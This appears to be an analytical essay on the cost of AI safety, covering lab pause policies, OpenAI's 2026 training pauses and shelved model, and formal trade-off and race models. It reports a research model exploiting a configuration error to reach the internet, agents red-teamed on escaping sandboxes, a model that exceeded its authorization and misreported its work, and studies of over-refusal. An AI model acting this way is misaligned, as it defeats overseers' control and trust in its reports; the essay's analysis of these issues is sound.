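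Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) lists the conditions under which the company will delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

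According to City AM, the February change meant that pauses would no longer apply if Anthropic believed it did not lead its competitors. The July text also allows for a delay when competitors are careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

Anthropic gives competition as the reason. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

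The change shows that Anthropic expects a long pause on its own to be damaging, and so believes in a gap of the date kind. It doesn't show how large the gap is or that Anthropic has ever suffered from one. According to the policy, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, which lets it keep developing and selling its models.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. An advocate of the change replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The advocate concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the old promise was binding.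 If the advocate is right, the promise always depended on what competitors did, and the February change mainly made this explicit.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its most advanced training after finding safety risks in Astra, then its next model (Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). It paused such training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

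During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, so the pause lasted about four weeks at most.

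The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. They are weak evidence about whether it could stop for six months, which would give competitors time to release new models. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers. A pause in training affects customers only if it delays a product.

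Cutting off internet access is a clearer case of a safety dial, because OpenAI restricted what its models may do during training and kept training them. The restriction might make the models worse at tasks that involve the web, or it might hardly reduce their capabilities. Finding out would require comparing models trained with and without internet access.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

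In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what work it had done.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company claimed that the model beat Anthropic's best version of Fable on a test of complex professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the shelved release and the pauses had evidently not driven investors away, though they may have lowered the valuation.

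This is the closest any event of 2026 comes to a measurable gap, because OpenAI held back a specific product for safety reasons. Its customers waited between a few weeks and two months longer for an improved Astra. Meanwhile, Anthropic offered Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model on the market. OpenAI may have lost sales as a result, but nobody knows whether GPT-6.1 would have won them. There is also no clear sign that Opus 5.5 was the less safe design, so even proven losses to Anthropic would not show that safe designs lose to less safe ones.

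The faults that OpenAI described would also have bothered customers. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants the agent to follow its instructions and report truthfully what it did. GPT-6.1 may therefore have been a worse product as well as a less safe one, and holding it back may have hurt OpenAI's business less than a benchmark comparison would suggest. A model that pleased its users and endangered only other people would be a harder test of whether safe designs can compete.

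## How the three trade-offs depend on each other and where they come apart

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it may have lost sales, researchers' time and model performance at once, and nobody outside the company can separate these losses. The trade-offs are easier to separate in invented cases, because we can design each case to contain only one.

### Three cases

Case A has within-run conflict because safety training lowers a model's score on some task from 80 to 76, and no available method reaches the same level of safety with a higher score. The method is public, and a law requires every seller to use it. There is no research-resource competition, because the method already exists and needs no more work. There is also no competitiveness gap if every seller's model loses the same four points. That assumption could easily be false, since Niu's Llama model lost far more from the same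 safety training than the Qwen model did. A law that binds every seller can therefore still favour some of them.

In case B, a laboratory has 100 researchers working on capability and moves ten of them to safety for a year. They develop a method that doesn't lower any of the model's scores or make it more expensive to use, and the laboratory publishes it. Capability research has lost ten working years, so safety and capability did compete for researchers. But a model with the method performs as well as one without it, is as cheap, and can be released as early.

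The laboratory may still fall behind. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, as in the earlier budget model, ninety researchers make 95% of the progress of a hundred, and the laboratory finishes its year's work almost three weeks late. A rival can adopt the published method for free and lose no time. Safety made the laboratory uncompetitive in a sense, but the definitions from AI Impacts apply to systems, not laboratories, and the rival can sell the safe system too. If two rivals differed only in whether they used the method, neither would have an advantage.

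The laboratory also falls behind only because its rivals keep their capability research to themselves. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an industry in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so no laboratory can get ahead. There, the laboratory in case B would keep level with its rivals, and all of them would progress slightly more slowly. Gan points out that in practice laboratories publish after a delay and keep some research private.

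In case C, the company that sells the model has a person approve important actions, such as payments, which adds 20% to the cost of each task. This creates a competitiveness gap, because rivals sell an equally good model without approval and buyers won't pay the extra 20% for approval. Nobody changes the model, so its score stays the same, and no research is lost because the people who approve the actions were never researchers.

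The 20% may rise. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, argued that keeping a person in the loop will become extremely burdensome, because an organisation now takes weeks to discuss results and decide what to do, while an AI system could go ahead within milliseconds. The financial burden can grow too. If approval costs two dollars, it adds 20% when the AI's share of a task costs ten dollars, but 200% when that share falls to one dollar.

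| Case | Within-run conflict | Research-resource competition | Competitiveness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: compulsory safety training | Yes, the score falls from 80 to 76 | No, the method already exists | No, every seller loses four points |
| B: a year of safety research | No, the score stays the same | Yes, capability research loses ten working years | No, anyone can use the method free |
| C: human approval | No, the model stays the same | No, no researcher changes jobs | Yes, each task costs 20% more |

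There are six ways to infer one of the three trade-offs from another, and each fails in one of these cases. Such an inference can still be right about a particular product, but it needs an extra premise that links the two trade-offs.

### From a lower score to lost customers

People probably make the inference from within-run conflict to a competitiveness gap more often than the others. It needs four premises:

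1. Buyers value the ability that the model lost.
2. The seller can't buy it back cheaply, for instance with extra computing power.
3. Rivals may leave out the safety measure.
4. Buyers won't pay enough for the safety to make up for the loss.

Let $v$ be what one point of the score is worth to a buyer per month, $r$ the monthly cost of recovering all four points with extra computing power, and $u$ the most the buyer would pay for the safety. If a rival sells the same model without the safety training at the same price, the safe seller loses the buyer when

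$$\min(4v,\, r) > u.$$

The left side is the smaller of two amounts, the cost of recovering the points and their value to the buyer, because the seller will recover the points if the cost is lower. The table starts with case A, where every premise except the third is true for the buyer, and then changes one thing at a time.

| Version of case A | Rival without safety training | Value of the four points | Cost of recovering them | Value of the safety to the buyer | Does the buyer leave? |
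|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law applies | No | $12 | $20 | $2 | No |
| The legislature repeals the law | Yes | $12 | $20 | $2 | Yes |
| Repeal, but the buyer only writes letters | Yes | $0 | $20 | $2 | No |
| Repeal, but a cheap second attempt recovers the points | Yes | $12 | $1 | $2 | No |
| Repeal, but the buyer has to pay for accidents | Yes | $12 | $20 | $15 | No |

The gap appears only in the second row, although the model loses the same four points in every row.

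Leike includes the third premise in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, where he writes that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain significant taxes "if there is no enforcement of universal alignment standards". He also assumes that all companies start with roughly equally capable models. Without that assumption, a seller whose model dropped from 90 to 86 after safety training could keep its customers, although its lead would shrink from ten points to six.

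As the cases of DALL·E 2 and InstructGPT suggested, the fourth premise is most likely to be true when a safety measure mainly protects people other than the buyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts harm to third parties as a typical market failure. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the opposite case, in which accidents harm the buyer. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Such errors hurt the agency's own business, so it will pay the provider for a safer model or do extra safety training itself. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies to everyday errors that hurt the buyer.

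### The other five inferences

| Inference | Premises it needs | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| From within-run conflict to research-resource competition | The company does research to reduce the loss instead of accepting it. The people, money or chips for that research would otherwise have gone to capability research. | A |
| From research-resource competition to within-run conflict | The safety work uses computing power from the fixed budget of the training run. That computing power would have raised the capability score, and no available method needs less of it. | B |
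| From research-resource competition to a competitiveness gap | The lost capability research would have improved a product that buyers want. Every seller of the safe design has to bear a similar loss, rivals may avoid it by selling an unsafe design, and buyers won't pay enough for the safety to make up for it. | B |
| From a competitiveness gap to within-run conflict | The safe design loses because of its scores and not its price or date. No available training method reaches the same safety with better scores. | C |
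| From a competitiveness gap to research-resource competition | The company responds to lost sales by moving people, money or chips from safety research to capability research. | C |

Case B would become a competitiveness gap if the laboratory's method worked only on the model it was developed for, so that every new model needed another ten working years of research. Publishing the research would then save a rival very little work, and anyone who wanted to sell the safe design would fall almost three weeks behind those who didn't. Whether a laboratory's loss is also a disadvantage of the design therefore depends on how far the research carries over to other models.

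A mistaken inference can lead a company to work on the wrong problem. If the company in case C took its lost sales as evidence of within-run conflict, it might have its engineers improve the safety training, which would not reduce the delay caused by approvals. The engineers could help more by speeding up approvals or working out which actions don't need approval.

The last inference in the table is easy to overlook. A company that loses sales may cut safety and capability research by the same proportion, which reduces both without moving resources from one to the other.

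### How the trade-offs affect each other over time

The three cases describe a single moment. Over several years, each trade-off can make the others better or worse.

Research can reduce within-run losses, as Fu and colleagues did with on-policy training. A smaller loss gives companies less reason to skip the safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* states that safety techniques are "more likely to be implemented when they incur a low safety tax".

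That remark is a plausible premise linking a method's tax to its adoption. The experiments measured the tax, but not whether any developer adopted the method as a result. The remark is also a weaker claim than saying that a competitiveness gap exists. A developer without rivals might reject a method because it is too complicated, and a law can make every developer adopt a method even if its tax is high.

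Market pressure can in turn affect the research budget. Tsoy finds that competition gives firms a reason to outdo each other on safety, but also lowers their profits and so their ability to invest. Gan cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when an industry splits into more firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts toward speed, which is similar in direction to the second effect Tsoy describes.

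These links can form a loop, in which a costly method loses customers, the company cuts the research that would have made it cheaper, and the method stays costly. Suppose a company has ten safety researchers, each of whom removes 5% of the remaining loss per year. If all ten stay, a loss of four points shrinks to two after a year, one after two years and half a point after three. But suppose that every lost point drives away customers, and that management responds by moving 2.5 researchers from safety to product work. If $L_t$ is the loss in year $t$ and $R_t$ the number of safety researchers who remain, then

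$$R_t = 10 - 2.5\,L_t, \qquad L_{t+1} = L_t\,(1 - 0.05\,R_t).$$

When the loss is four points, all ten researchers leave for product work and the loss never shrinks. If a university publishes an improvement that cuts the loss to two points, five researchers stay, and the loss falls to 1.5 points after one year, about 1.0 after two and 0.65 after three. A law requiring every seller to use the method for one year would have the same effect. No seller would lose customers to a less safe rival that year, so all ten researchers would stay and halve the loss to two points.

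The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that research could eventually remove the whole loss, which would be false if part of it were unavoidable. It also assumes that safety research gets no lasting funding from outside the company, although charities and governments do provide it. But the model shows how a company using the same method can get stuck or recover depending on the size of the initial loss, so temporary help could have a lasting effect.

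A permanent law would change the loop in another way. If every seller has to use a safety method that lowers capability by four points, a seller that finds a version lowering it by only two gains an advantage. Competition would then encourage research into safety methods that reduce capability less. It would also give the laboratory in case B a reason to keep its method secret, which would leave the other sellers with the old loss.

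### Whether all three are really one price

An economist might object that the three trade-offs are one trade-off in different units, because every loss has a price. The company in case A could calculate what it would pay for enough extra computing power to recover the four points, as in Leike's conversion. In case B, it could add up the ten salaries, and in case C, multiply the surcharge by the number of tasks. Suppose the results are $12 million a year for A, $5 million once for B, and $20 million a year for C. If the three measures protect people equally well and the company can afford only one, it should choose B. It could not make this comparison without a common unit.

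Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and who picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two ways a laboratory could give more computing power to safety research. The laboratory devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It can take computing power from capability research, which is research-resource competition. Or it can take it from customers, which leaves capability research alone but makes the service worse, and could create a competitiveness gap if rivals don't do the same. Gan measures both options by the services that customers lose, now or later.

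Whether it is better to take computing power for safety from customers or from capability research depends on how much of the computing power freed when capability research ends can be used by customers. If they can use all of it, delaying the end of that research deprives them of a lot of service. In the baseline calculation, each unit of lost service then removes 0.084 units of catastrophe risk when the computing power comes from customers, but only 0.062 when it comes from capability research. If customers can't use any of the freed computing power, the figure for capability research rises to 0.111, which makes it the better source. The calculation assumes a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the comparison matters more than the absolute figures.

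So a common unit can settle a real question. But Gan's model also needs a second limit, that no capability milestone be delayed by more than twelve months, to represent a rival who could overtake the laboratory. Taking computing power from customers delays no milestone, while taking it from capability research delays all the later ones. Two options that lose the same amount of services can therefore leave the laboratory in different positions in a race.

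A single figure for the usefulness lost to safety training also hides differences between groups of users. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four chat models with copies that lacked the mechanism behind refusals. They gave both versions harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in English and in translation into five other languages, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. They measured the loss by how often the judge preferred the copy's answer. It was greater in most of the other languages than in English. Chinese speakers got almost the same protection as English speakers but lost more usefulness in most of the models. In one model, the loss looked small for some languages only because the safety training hardly worked in them.

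The measure counts how often an answer was worse but not how much worse, so one can't convert it into money. It still shows that an average can mislead. If 80% of a model's users each lose one dollar's worth of usefulness and the other 20% each lose six, the average loss is two dollars, though no user loses that amount. People outside the market also lose when a company skips a safety measure, and their losses don't appear in the company's accounts.

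The law settles the matter in case A, a research director decides in case B, and the company's sales department or a customer who can turn approval off may decide in case C. The research director can't use what a customer saves by turning approval off. Redwood Research warns that developers don't necessarily choose safety measures by cost efficiency. If a company adopts a measure because its board is alarmed or a regulator insists, making another measure cheaper may not change the company's choice.

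The price in case C also doesn't show that a law requiring every seller to have a person approve important actions would remove the competitive disadvantage but not the extra cost.

Gan's model of racing laboratories illustrates how much this can matter. It covers the period from the first AI that automates AI engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, but a rule that binds all of them would lengthen it to 69 months. Under the rule, slowing down would still delay their profits, but none of them would lose its place to the others. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. About nine tenths of the incentive to finish in 18 months comes from the contest for first place. This figure depends partly on the method, since Gan assumes how fast the laboratories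 race and attributes to the contest whatever part of the incentive the other motives can't explain.

When the costs are paid also matters. The $5 million in case B is a single payment, while the $20 million in case C could come from adding 20 cents to each of 100 million one-dollar tasks every year. That surcharge reaches $5 million after 25 million tasks, or three months. An economist can compare the two costs by adding up the payments over several years. But two costs with the same total can still affect a market differently, because only a cost that recurs with every task makes each further task more expensive to supply. Tsoy finds this effect in the fees that firms pay for access to a language model. A fee for each use makes the firms produce less and use the model less, while a flat subscription leaves their production unchanged. The provider also invests more in safety when it charges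 subscriptions.

Krueger's more basic objection to the word "tax" is that it suggests a developer can pay and then have an aligned system. He adds that people who report a "negative alignment tax", meaning that alignment made a model better, overlook other costs, many of which come from finding out whether a system is safe. A price in money can leave out these costs too. The company that compared its three measures had to assume that they protect people equally well, and establishing that could cost more than the measures themselves.

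The economist could answer most of these points by calculating a separate price for each payer, each year and each set of laws. That would be more accurate than a single price, but it would bring back the distinctions the single price was supposed to replace, because the company would again have to ask whether a loss comes from the training, the research budget or the competition.

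## What simple formal models of the trade-off include and leave out

Measuring every loss separately for each party that bears it, each year and each set of laws would take more data than anyone has. Theorists therefore use toy models, which are deliberately simplified mathematical models that show what follows from a few assumptions. A toy model must omit most of the world, which is a problem only when someone draws a conclusion about what it omits. Two papers from 2026 model only the training of a single system, but several older models deal with research spending and races between developers.

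### Safety and capability as directions

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) tries to define the alignment tax mathematically. Each layer of a language model turns the input text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Some evidence supports this, including work Young cites in which a model's refusals depended largely on a single direction.

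Let $v$ be the safety direction and $c$ a capability direction, both of length 1, with an angle $\alpha$ between them. Safety training shifts the points by some amount $\delta$, and the gains are inner products, as with the gradients earlier:

$$\Delta_S = \langle v, \delta\rangle, \qquad \Delta_C = \langle c, \delta\rangle.$$

The length of $\delta$ can't exceed $B$, which Young calls a budget. $B$ stands for the penalty that developers commonly impose when training changes a model's outputs too much.

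The greatest safety gain for a given change in capability is then

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

This follows from splitting the shift into two parts. The first part, a shift of $\Delta_C$ along $c$, produces the required change in capability and adds $\Delta_C\cos\alpha$ to safety. By Pythagoras, the second part, at right angles to $c$, can have length at most $\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$. Each unit of it adds at most $\sin\alpha$ to safety and doesn't affect capability.

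With $B = 1$, angles of 60° and 120° give these results.

| Change in capability | Greatest safety gain at 60° | Greatest safety gain at 120° |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The shift that maximises safety raises capability by 0.5 at 60° and lowers it by 0.5 at 120°. Young calls the whole curve a Pareto frontier, but at 60° the points with a capability change below 0.5 don't belong on it, because the point at 0.5 is better on both safety and capability.

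### A tax rate without a sign

Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as the square of the cosine:

$$\tau = \cos^2\alpha.$$

Angles of 60° and 120° both give a rate of 0.25, because squaring removes the minus sign. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but not whether one rises or falls as the other rises.

It does correctly give the greatest safety gain possible when capability must stay exactly at its old level, which is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, or 0.87 at both angles. But developers rarely object when a model becomes more capable. At 60°, a team that insisted on no change in capability would give up 0.5 of capability and 0.13 of safety and gain nothing in return.

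The problem is clearest at $\alpha = 0$, where the equation reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. Yet Young describes the trade-off at this angle as "linear and unavoidable" in the introduction, and later states that any safety gain there comes with a nearly equal loss of capability. That loss occurs at 180°, where $\Delta_S = -\Delta_C$ and the tax rate is also 1. Young's description would fit if $v$ pointed toward danger, such as knowledge of how to make a poison, because safety training would then push the model away from both $v$ and $c$. Young does discuss removing a dangerous capability in the later passage, but in the equations, movement along $v$ is a gain in safety.

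The earlier definition of within-run conflict distinguishes these cases. Let $C^*(s)$ be the greatest change in capability that a shift can achieve while raising safety by at least $s$, again with $B = 1$.

| Angle | Tax rate | $C^*(0)$ | $C^*(0.5)$ | $C^*(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
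| 180° | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

There is no conflict at 0°, and at 60° it begins only when the required safety gain exceeds 0.5. Young writes that the trade-off vanishes at 90°, which is true relative to the starting model, because the safest shift leaves capability unchanged. But the team could have used the same limited shift to raise capability by 1, and before-and-after tests can't detect that loss.

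The remedy is to report $\cos\alpha$ itself. Young suggests measuring the tax rates before training so that developers know which abilities will be affected. If they also had the sign of $\cos\alpha$, they would know which abilities are likely to improve.

Young's corollary on "negative tax" does use the sign. If a desired gain in capability points partly toward safety, it adds to the safety gain. At 60°, safety can rise by 0.98 if capability rises by 0.3, compared with 0.87 if capability is fixed. At 120°, the same capability gain reduces the possible safety gain to 0.68. The corollary is correct, and it contradicts Young's statement that a tax rate of 1 means every safety gain requires a loss of capability.

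Young argues that holding a capability fixed can improve the trade-off between two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, if they pull that capability in opposite directions. But the theorem measures each goal against the maximum it could reach alone, and fixing the capability lowers that maximum. Suppose the two goals are at right angles to each other, and reasoning lies at 60° to one and 120° to the other. If reasoning is free to change, both goals can reach 71% of their maximum, which is 1. If reasoning is fixed, both can reach 82% of their maximum, but that maximum is now 0.87, so each goal still reaches only 0.71. A constraint only removes options, so it can't make the model safer on both goals than it could have been before.

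### Larger models and larger shifts

Young also derives a prediction about scale. A model represents more features than its space has dimensions, so even unrelated features have to overlap a little. Young splits the tax rate into an intrinsic part, which comes from the tasks themselves, and a part caused by this crowding. On average, the crowding adds about $m/d$ to the tax rate, where $m$ is the number of abilities that overlap with safety only by accident and $d$ is the number of dimensions.

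With 400 such abilities, a space of 4,000 dimensions adds 0.10 to the tax rate and a space of 8,000 adds 0.05. But if the larger model also has 800 such abilities, the addition stays at 0.10. Young covers this case too, so the model predicts that this part of the tax falls with size only if the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of abilities. The intrinsic part would remain at any size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may require the same understanding of a reader's beliefs and emotions as manipulation does.

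Young proposes plotting each task's tax rate against model size to see which rates fall and which level off, but has not tested the prediction. The missing sign would matter here too, because a rate that levels off might belong to an ability that always conflicts with safety or to one that always helps it.

Young acknowledges several other limits. The directions may not exist in the simple form assumed, and they may rotate when training changes the model a lot. The analysis covers average behaviour, so it doesn't apply to someone who searches for the one request that defeats the model's safety training. It also takes the safety direction as given. If $v$ captures only a tendency to use cautious phrases, a model can move far along it and lose little capability without becoming any safer.

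*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a reason to take the limit on large changes seriously. It argues that training on a harmless new task can reduce safety because of curvature, which Young's frontier has no term for. Suppose the task and safety directions are at right angles, so that a small shift for the task leaves safety unchanged. The effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance, so if it lowers safety by 0.1 for a shift of length 1, it will lower safety by roughly 0.4 for a shift of length 2.

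A measured loss alone is also not enough to work out the angle. Young interprets the large losses of reasoning that Huang's team found as a sign that reasoning lies close to safety. But the experiment with rewritten safety examples showed that much of such a loss can come from the training method, whatever the angle. Young doesn't count the model's agreement with earlier experiments as evidence for it, because many other models would fit them equally well.

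### One system at one moment

Young's model has one system, one shift and one developer, who already knows what safety means. It leaves out salaries, chips, rivals and buyers. The developer can't save part of $B$ for another project, since $B$ only limits how far the system may change. The angle therefore doesn't measure research-resource competition or a competitiveness gap. When a company adds human approval to its product, as in case C, nothing moves in the model's internal space, so both $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_C$ are zero even if half the customers leave.

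*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with more participants. An attacker and a defender play a game in which whatever one gains, the other loses, and an AI advises them without knowing which is which. In one example, someone who wants to be prepared asks how a coworker might try to make them unhappy. A bully could send the same message and use the answer as a list of ideas.

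They prove that an AI can't satisfy three conditions at once:

1. In every game, it tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his own best strategy.
3. Its advice is equally available to both.

The proof relies on the fact that finding either player's best strategy from scratch can be too difficult for both players. But either strategy can be computed from the other by solving a set of linear equations, which the theorem assumes the attacker can do. Advice that reveals the defender's best strategy therefore lets the attacker compute his own.

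This is stronger than an experimental result in one respect, because no training method could get around it. But the theorem concerns perfect help in every game, so it doesn't establish how much help an AI must withhold to prevent a given amount of harm. Partial help can still benefit the defender. In one of Mattsson's examples, the AI tells both players the truth in two of four possible situations and stays silent in the other two. This raises the defender's expected payoff from a half to three quarters, while telling them everything would leave it at a half. The theorem's conclusion about advice also depends on a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of computation. If the conjecture is false, the attacker might not need any help.

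The model from Mattsson's team has three players but still only one AI and a single exchange. No player decides how much to spend on research, and the attacker and defender compete with each other, not for customers. The result comes closest to within-run conflict, since it limits what any trained model could achieve. Market pressure appears only in the discussion, as a reason developers may not want to give deliberately imprecise advice.

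A company could escape the theorem's conclusion by checking its users and giving advice only to defenders. The checks would cost money and might drive some customers away. The company would avoid a conflict within the model but risk creating a competitiveness gap, which the theorem's setting can't represent.

### How much safety work a technology needs

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* starts with a function $S(C)$, the level of safety needed to avert the danger from a technology at capability level $C$. Cotton-Barratt measures both safety and capability by the total work invested in them, in dollars or researcher-months, so the ratio $S/C$ is a tax rate. A hypothetical technology might have these requirements.

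| Total invested in capability | Total safety investment needed | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | 10% |
| $100 million | $30 million | 30% |
| $1,000 million | $50 million | 5% |

Some safety problems are "once-and-done", such as making buildings from materials that don't burn. After someone finds the solution, $S$ levels off and the tax rate falls as the technology grows. Others are ongoing, like computer security, where each advance creates new ways to attack systems. Many technologies fall in between, posing a hard problem at some stage and requiring a smaller amount of work indefinitely after that.

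The main result is that spending a fixed percentage on safety can be enough on average but too little when the safety tax peaks. A society that always spent 10% on safety would be safe at the first and third levels in the table but not at the second. The tax's peak therefore matters as well as the rate at which it finally settles. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

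This model is mainly about research resources, but it doesn't establish that safety and capability research compete for them. It includes the amount of safety work needed but leaves out who would do it and what they would otherwise have done. The totals also combine research with the expense of applying safety measures to each product, so a rise in $S$ could mean more work for researchers or a higher price for customers. Only the higher price directly affects competitiveness.

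### What a developer will give up

The safety-usefulness model from Redwood Research adds a developer who chooses safety measures while limiting the loss of usefulness. For example, a company might accept a 10% slowdown and have three measures to choose from.

| Measure | Slowdown | Reduction in the chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring | 2% | 4 points |
| No internet access during training | 5% | 5 points |
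| Human approval | 8% | 4 points |

If the slowdowns and reductions add up, the company picks monitoring and the internet restriction, which together slow it by 7% and reduce the risk by nine points. It can't add human approval without exceeding its limit. If someone invents a way to approve actions that slows the company by only 3%, all three measures fit and the reduction rises to 13 points. Persuading the company to accept a slowdown of 15% would have the same effect. Redwood calls the first kind of progress an improvement in safety technology and the second an increase in the safety budget.

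The model fits two kinds of developer. A "rushed reasonable developer" agrees with the people who worry about safety but can't stop, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. The other kind cares less about the danger but makes concessions to people who have influence over it, such as valuable employees who could threaten to quit. Redwood finds that capability research can increase the reasonable developer's spending on safety. If further progress matters less to a developer that has already made a lot, a more capable developer will give up more speed for safety. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread to other companies.

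The trade-off the model covers depends on how one defines usefulness. One of Redwood's several definitions is the speed at which the developer progresses toward its goals, so a safety measure might set the developer back as much as a 20% slowdown of all its computing power and labour would. This is close to research-resource competition and to the date part of a competitiveness gap. Defining usefulness as a benchmark score would make the same diagram a model of within-run conflict.

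The diagram leaves out any reaction from the competitor who is a year behind. If that competitor also adopted monitoring and fell further behind, the reasonable developer could accept a greater slowdown. For measures that regulators or the public demand, Redwood recommends instead looking at political feasibility, which depends partly on how easily outsiders can check a measure.

### Races between developers

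Competitors do react in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its progress is

$$c - s,$$

and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

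Suppose there are $n$ teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\epsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\epsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to the team, so it gains $\epsilon se/\mu$. But it also has a chance of $1/n$ of winning anyway, and now with a more dangerous system, which loses it $\epsilon/n$. The two amounts balance when

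$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at $s = 1$ if the formula gives more than 1. At this level, which is called a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Range of skill $\mu$ | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
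|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a wider range of skill reduce the danger, while more teams usually increase it. Unexpectedly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill. Teams that know a rival is close behind cut back on safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it has little skill takes more risk to make up for it.

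This is a model of a competitiveness gap of the date kind, because the only reward goes to whoever finishes first. It doesn't explain why safety slows a team down. The expression $c-s$ assumes that each unit of safety takes away exactly one unit of progress. Suppose the loss were $k$ units instead, so that progress was $c-ks$. The same reasoning then gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{ken}.$$

For two teams with full enmity and $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster is 75% if $k$ is 2, 50% if $k$ is 1, and zero if $k$ is a half or less. The model can therefore predict a dangerous race or a perfectly safe one, depending on the value of $k$, which has to come from outside the model.

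Later race models change many of the assumptions but often still assume that safety reduces progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, again subtract safety from skill. But they let the team that is behind win sometimes, and its chance depends on how decisive the race is. In their formula, a lead of 0.5 gives the leading team a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10. They find that knowing everyone's skill is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when races are highly decisive, and safer otherwise. The advice about secrecy therefore changes considerably, even though the assumed loss of progress is the same.

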